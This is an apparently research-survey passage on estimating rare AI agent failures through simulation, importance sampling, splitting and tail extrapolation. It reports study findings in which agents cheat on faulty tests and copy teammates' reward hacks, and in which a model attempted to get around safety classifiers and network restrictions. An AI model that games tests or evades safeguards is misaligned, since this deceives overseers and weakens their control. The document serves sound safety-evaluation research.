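Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated users with 451 people. Both groups used the same customer-service agent on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users were more polite and uniform, gave more information at the start and complained less about mistakes. Their messages were also less often short: 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulated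 users.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. The agent also failed in different ways with simulated users than with real people. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people in evaluations of assistants.

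These comparisons concern common outcomes. The first study included 495 conversations with people across 165 tasks. If 1 in 1,000 users behaves in some dangerous way, there is a 61% chance that none of those conversations includes that behavior.

Rare user behaviour can determine the risk. Suppose real users paste a password into the chat in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the agent leaks it 1 time in 10. The chance of a leak is then 1 in 10,000 per conversation. If the simulated user pastes a password in only 1 in 100,000 conversations, the estimated chance is 1 in 1,000,000, even if the simulation is otherwise perfect.

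Checks on simulated users can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal or making the user favour one agent. Three existing sets of quality measures each detected five or six of them. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users who accepted broken work than for the unmodified ones. A new set of measures detected all ten, but the researchers designed it after finding these gaps, so it may do less well on other faults.

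Anthropic tested how well a version of its Mythos 5.1 model without the usual refusals could run an influence campaign. It classified the test as inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated people.

Simulated software can be unrealistic too. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the rate of a form of cheating they call calculator hacking. The estimate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute this and most of their other large errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, not to changes in what users asked.

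The judge also makes errors. In the airline and retail tasks, an automatic check compares the final database with the expected one. People rated 71% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. When failures are rare, most of the runs that even a good judge flags are false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 run in 1,000 and the agent fails in 1 run in 100,000, there are about 100 false alarms for each real failure. People can read the flagged runs and discard the false alarms, but they will not find a failure that the judge missed unless they also read unflagged runs.

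### Short tests of long runs

Even with a perfect simulator and judge, a short test may say little about a long run. Consider three possibilities:

- Every deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step.
- One deployment in 100 has a lasting fault that gives it a 1 in 100 chance of failing at each step, and the others never fail.
- The chance of failing is 1 in 55,000 at the first step, twice that at the second, three times that at the third, and so on.

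The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen deployment fails at least once.

| Steps | Same risk everywhere | Faulty 1% of deployments | Rising risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.63% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 99.99% |

Ten-step tests give almost the same failure rate in all three cases, but at 1,000 steps the rates differ by a factor of up to 100.

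If failures don't end a deployment, the first two cases both average one failure per 10,000 steps. With the same risk everywhere, only about 5% of the deployments that fail within 1,000 steps do so more than once, while a faulty deployment fails about ten times in that span. An operator who sees repeated failures in the same few deployments can therefore look for a lasting cause, such as a bad instruction in the agent's memory.

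Restarting a failed deployment also helps distinguish these two cases. Its chance of failing again within ten steps is 9.6% if it is faulty, but 0.1% if the risk is the same for every deployment.

A rising risk is harder to detect. In 10,000 ten-step runs, there would be about ten failures. They would occur at step 7 on average, compared with step 5.5 if the risk were constant. Ten failures are barely enough to detect that difference, and they cannot show whether the risk keeps rising after step 10.

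The same uncertainty affects rates observed in real use. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the attempts were independent, 9.5% of runs with 1,000 outputs would contain at least one attempt. If a few deployments accounted for most of the attempts, far fewer runs would contain one.

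### Measured failure rates and run length

Longer tests generally find more failures. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a simulated user tries to lead an agent into unsafe behaviour. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 5% after one turn to 22% over the full conversation for GPT-4o, and from 12% to 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Part of the increase came from the simulated user adapting to the agent's replies. When it could not see the agent's previous reply, GPT-4o's rate was 11% instead of 22%.

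*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found a smaller increase in the failure rate, from 43.3% with at most four turns to 49.4% with at most ten. A constant risk per turn would have raised the rate to 76%. The rate probably rose less than that because some scenarios lead to failure quickly and others seldom do, although conversations that ended early would also have limited the increase. For failures that involve accumulated errors, the rate rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. Both tests use an adversary, so their rates are not forecasts for ordinary users.

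Agents can also fail without an attacker. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that break a safety rule they received many turns earlier, and found a violation rate of 11.5% for GPT-5.5. They also proved that a violation is eventually almost certain if the risk at each step stays above a sequence of numbers whose sum is infinite. A falling risk can meet this condition. For example, if the risk at step t is 0.001/t, the sum is infinite, but the chance of a violation within a million steps is only 1.4%. The theorem therefore does not show how dangerous a run of a given length is.

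*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, suggests one reason risk may rise during a run. Agents often compress their history to save space, and the compression may drop a safety rule that has not yet been relevant. A test that ends before the first compression cannot reveal this. The survey also describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes for more than 20 million tokens (pieces of text). Capable models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered, and an average profit would not show these failures.

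Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises, falls or stays constant as an agent works. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a research group that plots agents' success rates against the time people need for the same tasks. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk is constant per minute of human working time. If so, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 20 minutes. Ord later concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on.

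However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual curves of success against task length cannot show that the risk falls. These curves can look the same if every task has a constant risk but some tasks are harder than others. The hard tasks fail early, so the average risk among the remaining tasks declines, as in the example with the faulty deployments.

Running each task more than once provides the missing information. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, an agent is as likely to succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as on one run of a two-hour task. If the risk rises in proportion to the time already spent, two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a task of about 1.4 hours. Both comparisons hold even if tasks differ in difficulty, as long as the mix of difficulties is the same at every length and the runs are independent.

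Zhao applied this method to two releases of METR's data and found no model with clear evidence of a falling risk. In the older release, the results for all five leading models excluded a constant or falling risk under the method's assumptions. In the newer one, the results excluded it for three of the five leading models that had runs from separate batches. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, they excluded it for none of ten models. Long tasks may also be harder for agents in ways that human working times don't capture, which would look the same as a rising risk. Testing the same task at several lengths could separate the two explanations. The data also concern failure to complete a task, which is usually harmless.

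*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) measured accuracy at individual steps in 10,664 runs of artificial tasks, mostly with small or older models. In long runs, accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so one mistake also lowered accuracy at later steps. The drop therefore does not by itself show that a first mistake becomes more likely as a run goes on.

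Mittal also projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100, based on an average reliability of 0.61 per step. A constant 0.61 would give only 2% at 8 steps. The projection may therefore average over models and tasks with different reliabilities, which again makes the risk per step appear to fall.

### Failures that spread between agents

The calculations so far treat deployments as independent, but agents that share work can copy each other's failures. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. They were told to report any task they could not complete and not to write special code to get around a test.

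Most experiments used one OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record included a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record included only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

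Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled previous work from six neighbours. Each network contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On the first of two problems, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

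The comparison between neighbours was not randomised, so the experiments that changed only the record are better evidence that agents copy each other. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are more informative about how cheating spreads than about how often it would start in real use.

Agents copying each other can make a mass failure far more likely without changing the average failure rate. Suppose cheating spreads to 30% of the agents in 1% of networks, and no agents cheat in the other networks. On average, 0.3% of agents cheat. If each agent instead had an independent 0.3% chance of cheating, the probability that 30% of a 256-agent network cheated would be about 10⁻¹²⁸.

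Grouping agents into networks also means a test provides less evidence, because ten thousand agents in networks of 256 make up only 39 networks. If none of the agents cheats, the upper 95% limit on the share of networks with an outbreak is about 7%, not 3 in 10,000. Testing each agent alone would provide no evidence about outbreaks.

### From 10,000 runs to a billion

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that even a one-in-a-billion chance of failure can lead to many failures if more than a billion people use agents continuously. If a billion people each started ten runs a day, about ten runs would fail each day.

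A test of 10,000 runs cannot show whether the failure rate is as low as one in a billion. By the 3/n rule, a test without failures is still consistent with a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion runs of the same kind. To show the lower rate, a developer would need about three billion test runs without a failure.

If the real runs are longer than the test runs, the result also depends on how the risk changes over a run. Suppose the 10,000 test runs last ten steps each and a billion deployments last 1,000 steps each. The table applies the same limit of 3 in 10,000 to the three patterns described earlier.

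| Pattern of risk | Deployments that could fail |
|---|---|
| Lasting faults in a few deployments | 3 million |
| Same risk at every step everywhere | 30 million |
| Risk rising in proportion to the step number | 935 million |

These figures assume that the simulator, the judge and the mix of users are all accurate. They are also averages, and failures with a shared cause can be distributed very differently from independent ones. If each run independently has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, a billion runs will produce about 1,000 failures, almost always between 900 and 1,100. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance that a faulty update makes all billion runs fail, the average is still 1,000, but the actual number is almost always zero and very rarely a billion.

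## Which sampling methods reach events too rare to see?

Two methods can estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure from about ten thousand rollouts, far too few for plain Monte Carlo. Importance sampling draws rollouts from an altered distribution in which failure is common, then corrects the estimate for the change. Splitting divides the path to failure into more likely steps and copies the rollouts that get closer to failure. Either method can reduce the work by a factor of thousands or more, but can also miss one of the ways the system fails, which usually makes the estimate too low.

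### Importance sampling

Let p(y) be the original probability of a rollout y, and q(y) its probability under the altered distribution. The analyst draws N rollouts from q and gives each one a weight w(y) = p(y)/q(y). The estimated failure probability is

(1/N) Σ w(yᵢ)F(yᵢ)

where F is 1 for a rollout that fails and 0 for any other. On average this equals Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × F(y) = Σ p(y)F(y), which is the true failure probability. The estimate is therefore unbiased, provided that q gives some probability to every failure that is possible under p.

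The dock robot has a one-in-a-million chance of being past the edge at a given late step. The program can add 2.07 cm to the last bump before that step, and to each earlier bump 0.9 times as much as to the one after it. These additions follow the most likely path to the edge, as in the first-order reliability method. They move the robot's average final position to the edge, so half of the rollouts end past it. A rollout that ends z standard deviations from the line has the weight exp(11.3 − 4.75z), so one that ends just past the edge counts as about 12 millionths of a failure. With these weights, a relative error of 10% takes about 540 rollouts, compared with a hundred million for plain Monte Carlo.

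### Rare failures and uneven weights

Let P be the true failure probability and r the share of altered rollouts that fail. The average weight of a failed rollout is then P/r. Let D be the relative variance of the failed rollouts' weights, meaning their variance divided by the square of their average. The average of (wF)² is r(P/r)²(1 + D), so the relative variance of the estimate is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

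Yang and colleagues use this split to design their estimator. The first term is large when failures are scarce in the sample, and the second is large when some failures have much larger weights than others. Plain Monte Carlo has r = P and D = 0. In the dock example, r is 0.5 and D is about 2.2, so the bracket is about 5.4.

Making failures common is not enough. If the program instead adds 1.09 cm to every bump for 100 steps, the robot again ends at the edge on average, with half of the rollouts ending past it.

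| Bumps in the simulation | Share of rollouts past the edge | Rollouts for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in a million | 100 million |
| Push concentrated on the last steps | 50% | 540 |
| Same push at all 100 steps | 50% | 4 × 10⁴⁴ |

The steering has already corrected the early pushes, so they don't help move the robot over the edge. But they still affect the weight, making it vary enormously. A thousand rollouts with the steady push would typically put the chance of failure below one in a trillion, even though about 500 of them end past the edge.

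The best altered distribution is the original one restricted to failures. Every rollout then fails and has the same weight, so one rollout gives the exact failure probability. Building this distribution requires already knowing that probability, so analysts try to approximate the distribution instead.

*Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (Cohen, 2026) shows that finding a failure quickly and estimating the probability of failure require different sampling distributions. Suppose a system can fail along one path with a probability of 1 in 100 million, or along any of a million other paths with a probability of 1 in a trillion each. The first path is by far the most likely single failure, but it accounts for about 1% of the total probability. A search that always finds that path is useful for debugging but gives a poor estimate of the total risk.

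### A missed path makes the estimate look stable

Suppose the dock robot's controller also crashes in 1 rollout in 100,000, and a crash always sends the robot over the edge. The total risk is then 11 in a million. An analyst who doesn't know about the crashes alters only the bumps. There is a 90% chance that none of 10,000 altered rollouts contains a crash. If none does, the estimate is about 1 in a million with a calculated relative error of about 2%, although the true risk is 11 times as high.

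An altered distribution can even make the missed path rarer than it was under the original one. *Monte-Carlo acceleration* (2017), a study of reliability in industrial systems, calls this over-biasing. The missed failures would have huge weights if they were sampled, but none are, so the observed weights look similar.

The usual diagnostic has the same blind spot. It is the effective sample size,

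(Σw)² / Σw²

which equals the number of rollouts if all weights are equal and falls towards one if a single weight dominates. A low value is a clear warning. A high value shows only that the failures in the sample have similar weights, and Yang and colleagues caution that it can stay high while the sample misses important failures.

The choice of error measure can also hide underestimates. An estimate of zero has a relative error of only 100%, while an estimate ten times too high has a relative error of 900%. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 10 billion, Yang and colleagues' estimates were mostly far too low, yet their mean squared relative error improved more over plain Monte Carlo for this event than for any other. They therefore measure errors in orders of magnitude and treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

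A partial safeguard is to draw half of the rollouts from the original distribution and calculate the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 2, and the estimate is at least as precise as plain Monte Carlo with half as many rollouts. But the crash that occurs in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts would probably still be missing from the sample.

### Long horizons

The weight of a rollout is a product with one factor for each step:

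w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T

Suppose the factors are independent and log-normal, and the logarithm of each has variance s². The logarithm of the product then has variance Ts². For a log-normal variable, the average of the square divided by the square of the average is the exponential of this variance, so the relative variance of the weight is

exp(Ts²) − 1

| Standard deviation of each log factor, s | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
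|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 8,100 | 10³⁹ |
| 0.5 | 11 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ |

Multiplying an entry by 100 gives the number of rollouts needed for a 10% relative error, even if every altered rollout fails. To keep the error the same over a longer horizon, s must shrink in proportion to 1/√T.

The median weight also falls below the average. With s = 0.3 and 100 steps, it is about 1/90 of the average, so a small sample usually gives an estimate that is too low. Eventually one rollout has nearly all the weight, which statisticians call weight degeneracy. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019) shows this with only five paths and six steps.

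The growth also occurs when the factors aren't log-normal. Suppose a program chooses between two actions at each step. The rule under study picks the first action 60% of the time, but the rollouts come from a rule that picks it 40% of the time. The average squared weight then grows by a factor of 0.6²/0.4 + 0.4²/0.6, or about 1.17, at each step, according to a formula in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). After 100 steps, the relative variance is about 5 million. The paper also proves that dividing the weights by their total, a common way of stabilizing them, does not remove the exponential growth.

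Simulation may understate the problem. In a worked example in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the exact variance of the weight rises from 2.8 after 4 steps to 73,000 after 32 and 5.8 billion after 64. But the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, because the rollouts that account for most of the variance were too rare to appear.

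Leaving out some of the factors can increase the variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) gives small examples where this happens, although over very long horizons, comparing how often each state occurs gives much lower variance than comparing whole histories. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), estimators that avoid the exponential growth require the expected outcome from each state to be easy to estimate, as it is when there are few states.

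The number of samples needed depends less on the number of steps than on the total difference between the original and altered distributions. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of the problem across several sciences, describes the required sample size as exponential in the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. In the dock example, the push concentrated on the last steps works equally well after 100 steps or 10,000, because almost all the earlier steps keep a weight close to one.

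### Splitting

Splitting leaves the probabilities of individual steps unchanged. It defines a series of levels, each closer to failure, such that no rollout can fail without passing all of them. The failure probability is then

P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level)

For the dock robot, the levels could be distances from the line:

1. Run 1,000 rollouts and count how many reach the first distance before the horizon.
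2. Save the position and time at which each of these first reached it.
3. Start 1,000 new rollouts from the saved points, with fresh bumps, and count how many reach the next distance.
4. Repeat until the last distance is the edge, then multiply the fractions.

Suppose there are nine levels, counting the failure itself, and each has a probability of 0.1 given the one before. The overall probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. With 1,000 rollouts per level, each estimated fraction has a relative variance of 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. If the estimates are independent, their relative variances add up to about 0.081, for a relative error of about 28%. This takes 9,000 rollouts, most of which start partway along. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 12 billion rollouts for the same precision.

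This is an ideal case. In practice, many copies share the same early history, so they provide less information than independent rollouts and the error is larger.

Widely spaced levels lose much of the benefit. With only three levels, each with probability 1 in 1,000, and the same 9,000 rollouts, each stage has three successes on average, and the relative error exceeds 100%. If any stage has no successes, the method stops and the estimate is zero. Using too many levels wastes computation on saving and restarting rollouts. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and Carnevali, 2026) describes both problems but calls the measure of progress towards failure the main factor in efficiency.

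A poor measure makes the method copy the wrong rollouts. In one example from Dengler and colleagues, a system with a backup power supply and a mains connection fails only if the backup fails first. Counting broken parts is a poor guide to the risk, because the order and timing of repairs matter. In the quickest sequence leading to failure, the backup has to break down twice, both times unusually early, while the mains lasts as long as it can. Dengler and colleagues improved the measures by accounting for all the times at which each part could still fail, and by stopping rollouts that can no longer reach failure before the horizon. This made the estimates substantially more accurate in their tests.

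No measure of progress helps much with failures that happen in a single step. If one huge bump carries the dock robot from near the line to beyond the edge, the robot passes every level at once, so there are no intermediate states to copy.

Lasting faults cause a different problem. Suppose 1 robot in 10,000 has a faulty wheel that makes a fall much more likely. With 1,000 initial rollouts, there is a 90% chance that none has this fault. Later stages copy the wheels from those rollouts, so they can't introduce the fault. A variant called subset simulation avoids this by randomly changing all the inputs, including lasting ones, and keeping the changes that leave the rollout beyond the current level. It can still miss a separate group of failures if small changes to the inputs don't lead to them.

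### Steering and copying together

A program can also combine importance sampling with splitting by steering rollouts towards failure, tracking their weights, and periodically copying those with large weights and dropping those with small ones. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a diffusion model trained to imitate climate simulations, to estimate the chance of combined heat and drought in the region of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

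The method was 9 to 1,413 times faster than plain Monte Carlo for probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Subedi and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the steering is, but poor steering can make its variance too large for the estimate to be practical.

### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

A language model usually chooses its tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and checking only one reply can miss harmful ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose tokens at random and replied to each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

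To estimate these probabilities with fewer replies, they sampled from a version of each model altered to comply more often but kept close enough to the original for the weights to remain usable. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Overall, it matched plain Monte Carlo with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

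Angell and colleagues checked the estimates against a sample of 10,000 ordinary replies per request. This check works well for probabilities of 1 in 100 but poorly near 1 in 10,000, where a sample contains only one harmful reply on average. They also left out requests whose samples contained no harmful replies, so the sample overestimated the probability for any remaining request whose true probability was well below 1 in 10,000. They report some estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, which are too small to check with 10,000 replies.

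The wording of the request can matter more than any sampling error. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. For one request to Phi-4, a rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, but chose ones whose probabilities they could check. In the main test, the event was a particular token appearing somewhere in a text of up to 50 tokens. In other tests, it was three particular tokens appearing, or a profanity score above a threshold. They tested 319 events in all, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2.

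For single tokens, they calculated the reference probability without waiting for the event. At each step of an ordinary rollout, the model assigns a probability to the target token, even if it samples a different one. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate, and every rollout contributes to it. For the rarest events, the reference had a relative error of about 1%.

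Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The program increases the penalty when the observed weights become too uneven. Yang and colleagues then asked how many samples it takes for 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, it took about 1,100 samples from the altered copy, compared with 92 million from the original. Even counting the training of the copy, the method was about 950 times more efficient. It was more than 800 times more efficient at every text length and level of accuracy they compared in this probability range.

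With 128 samples after training, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 1 in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. Estimates this rough cannot reliably distinguish 1 in a billion from 1 in 100 million, but plain Monte Carlo with 128 samples would almost certainly give zero.

The advantage was much smaller for more complicated events. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the altered copy had to cover every order, and the largest gain was 11-fold after counting the compute used for training. For the more common of these events, training used more compute than it saved. Gemma-2, the larger model, needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 on 10-token texts.

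### Rare replies across many prompts

The chance of failure in use also depends on which prompts people write. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied subset simulation to prompts instead of replies. Their method, RARETRAP, needs only the model's replies, so it also works on proprietary models. It searches for extremely long or repetitive replies, which can waste a lot of computation.

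The program uses a fixed rule based on another model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into prompts. It sends 1,000 of them to the model under test, keeps the 10% with the longest replies, and randomly changes these prompts to find others whose replies are also above that length cutoff. It then repeats the selection with the new set. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the three cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the prompts in the last stage led to replies of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a reply that long was therefore 0.1³ × 0.335, or 3.35 in 10,000, from 3,700 replies. The same number of prompts generated without this selection would have produced about one such reply. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

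Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain Monte Carlo in four cases, running RARETRAP five times in each. In each case, the average of its five estimates was within the 95% interval from plain Monte Carlo. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities these cases cover, and warn that ties between replies of equal length can bias the estimate.

The prompts are artificial, so the results don't measure how often models fail for ordinary users. Changing the rule that generates the prompts can change the results by up to two orders of magnitude. One Nvidia model produced overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts based on its own vocabulary, but to 0.9% of prompts based on another model's vocabulary. RARETRAP can still compare models on the same set of prompts.

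### Rare falls of a walking robot

A study by He and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a simulated four-legged robot failed on uneven ground. At each step, their risk-scoring model made dangerous bumps and hollows more likely, and the program corrected for this by multiplying importance weights over up to 30 steps. From 119,990 rollouts, they estimated a failure rate of 3.58 in 10,000 for the original controller. Their estimate for the improved system was 1.47 in 10,000.

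Plain Monte Carlo would have been feasible here, because the same number of ordinary rollouts would contain about 43 failures, enough for a relative error of about 15%. The altered terrain produced at least 681 failures of the original controller, but the gain in precision depends on how even their weights were.

Uneven weights were a more visible problem in a test of a real robot arm that had to pick up a banana. After weighting, the 50 trials had an effective sample size of only 12.4. The estimated failure rate of the original controller was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%.

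### From short replies to long agent runs

The study by Yang and colleagues covers texts of up to 50 tokens, while an agent can produce millions. If the token weights were independent and log-normal, keeping the relative variance of the whole text's weight below 1.7 would require a standard deviation per token of at most about 0.14 for 50 tokens, but 0.001 for a million. An analyst could avoid this limit by altering the model only at a few decisive moments, but would need to know in advance which ones they are.

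Responses from tools and users do not by themselves make the weights more uneven, because their probabilities cancel out of p/q when the altered agent works in the same environment as the original. Angell and colleagues use this to extend their formula to conversations with a simulated user, though they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The formula still requires the probability of every token the agent produces, which developers have for their own models but outside testers often lack.

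Splitting doesn't need token probabilities, but it requires saving and copying the whole state of the rollout, including the agent's files, its memory and any service it uses. This is possible with a simulated computer, but not with a real customer or a payment that has already gone through.

The search also needs a measure of progress toward failure. The ideal measure is the chance of eventual failure from the current point, but this is as hard to calculate as the original probability. Yang and colleagues point out that even GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token continuations. They suggest guiding the search with an event that must precede the failure, such as an attempt to issue a delete command when the failure is the loss of important data. But there may be no earlier sign when a destructive command follows hours of ordinary work.

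Checking the result is even harder. Yang and colleagues could calculate reference probabilities because their main event was the appearance of a single token. No similar calculation is available for a realistic agent failure with a probability of one in a billion, and checking an estimate to within 10% by plain Monte Carlo would take about 10¹¹ complete runs.

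## Can the chance of a rare failure be extrapolated from ordinary runs?

Unlike importance sampling and splitting, extrapolation does not need to produce failures to estimate how often they occur. An analyst measures how close ordinary runs come to failing, fits a curve to the closest calls and extends it to the point of failure. This works if rare failures are more extreme versions of the close calls. If they have a separate cause, ordinary runs may show no sign of them, and the estimate can be far too low.

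### The tail above a high threshold

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. One of its methods divides the data into blocks, such as years, and studies the largest value in each. Another, called peaks over threshold, studies every value above a high threshold u. *Beyond the Norm* (2025), a survey of synthetic data for rare events, notes that the second method uses the data more efficiently.

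*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) compares the main result to the central limit theorem. Sums of many different kinds of random variable approach a bell curve. In a similar way, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution, under weak conditions:

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape γ determines what kind of tail it is:

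- If γ is negative, the tail is bounded, and no value can exceed u + σ/|γ|.
- If γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. The tail of a bell curve slowly approaches this form as the threshold rises.
- If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and follows a power law with exponent 1/γ.

For example, if P(X > x) = cx⁻³, then the chance that X exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u, is (1 + y/u)⁻³. This is the formula with γ = 1/3 and σ = u/3.

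### A small error in the shape

Suppose 100 of 10,000 rollouts exceed a threshold, the scale is 1 cm, and disaster lies 10 cm above the threshold. The estimated chance of disaster is then 0.01 × (1 + 10γ)^(−1/γ).

| Shape γ | Share of the 100 excesses above 2 cm | Estimated chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 11% | zero |
| −0.05 | 12% | 1 in 100 million |
| 0 | 14% | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.1 | 16% | 1 in 100,000 |
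| 0.2 | 19% | 1 in 24,000 |

The data can hardly distinguish these cases. Raising the shape γ from zero to 0.1 increases the expected number of excesses above 2 cm from about 14 to 16, a difference that could easily be chance, but it makes disaster 22 times as likely. With 100 excesses and a true shape near zero, the usual estimate of γ has a standard error of about 0.1. Raising γ by one standard error therefore changes the estimated chance of disaster from 1 in 2.2 million to 1 in 100,000, and lowering it by one standard error changes that chance to zero.

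Using only the best estimate of γ can also understate the risk. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) instead averages forecasts over plausible parameter values. If γ in the example follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the average chance of disaster is about 5 in a million, more than ten times the figure for γ = 0.

Lowering the threshold provides more data but makes the formula less accurate, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

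### Forecasting a language model's worst replies

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) shows how to extrapolate from a test in which a language model never misbehaves. The paper gives each query an elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be 1 in 10,000 even if every reply so far has been harmless.

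Their method has four steps:

1. Find p for each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, which is −(ln n + b)/a.

A straight line here means the scores have an exponential tail, so the method assumes the shape γ is zero instead of estimating it.

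On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in 22,000, and the top 0.1% have at least 0.67%. Between these two thresholds, −ln p halves from 10 to 5. Halving it again for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast highest probability of about 8% among 10,000 queries and 29% among 100,000.

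Jones and colleagues justify assuming a straight line partly by analogy with training. A language model's average error falls along a fairly regular curve as training continues, and searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimization. The analogy makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it.

Most of their tests concerned requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries, then forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The longest forecasts therefore covered 900 times as many queries as the test set. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes the distribution of −ln p log-normal. They also forecast how many queries would exceed a given elicitation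 probability and the probability of at least one harmful reply.

| Forecast | Average error of the tail line | Average error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
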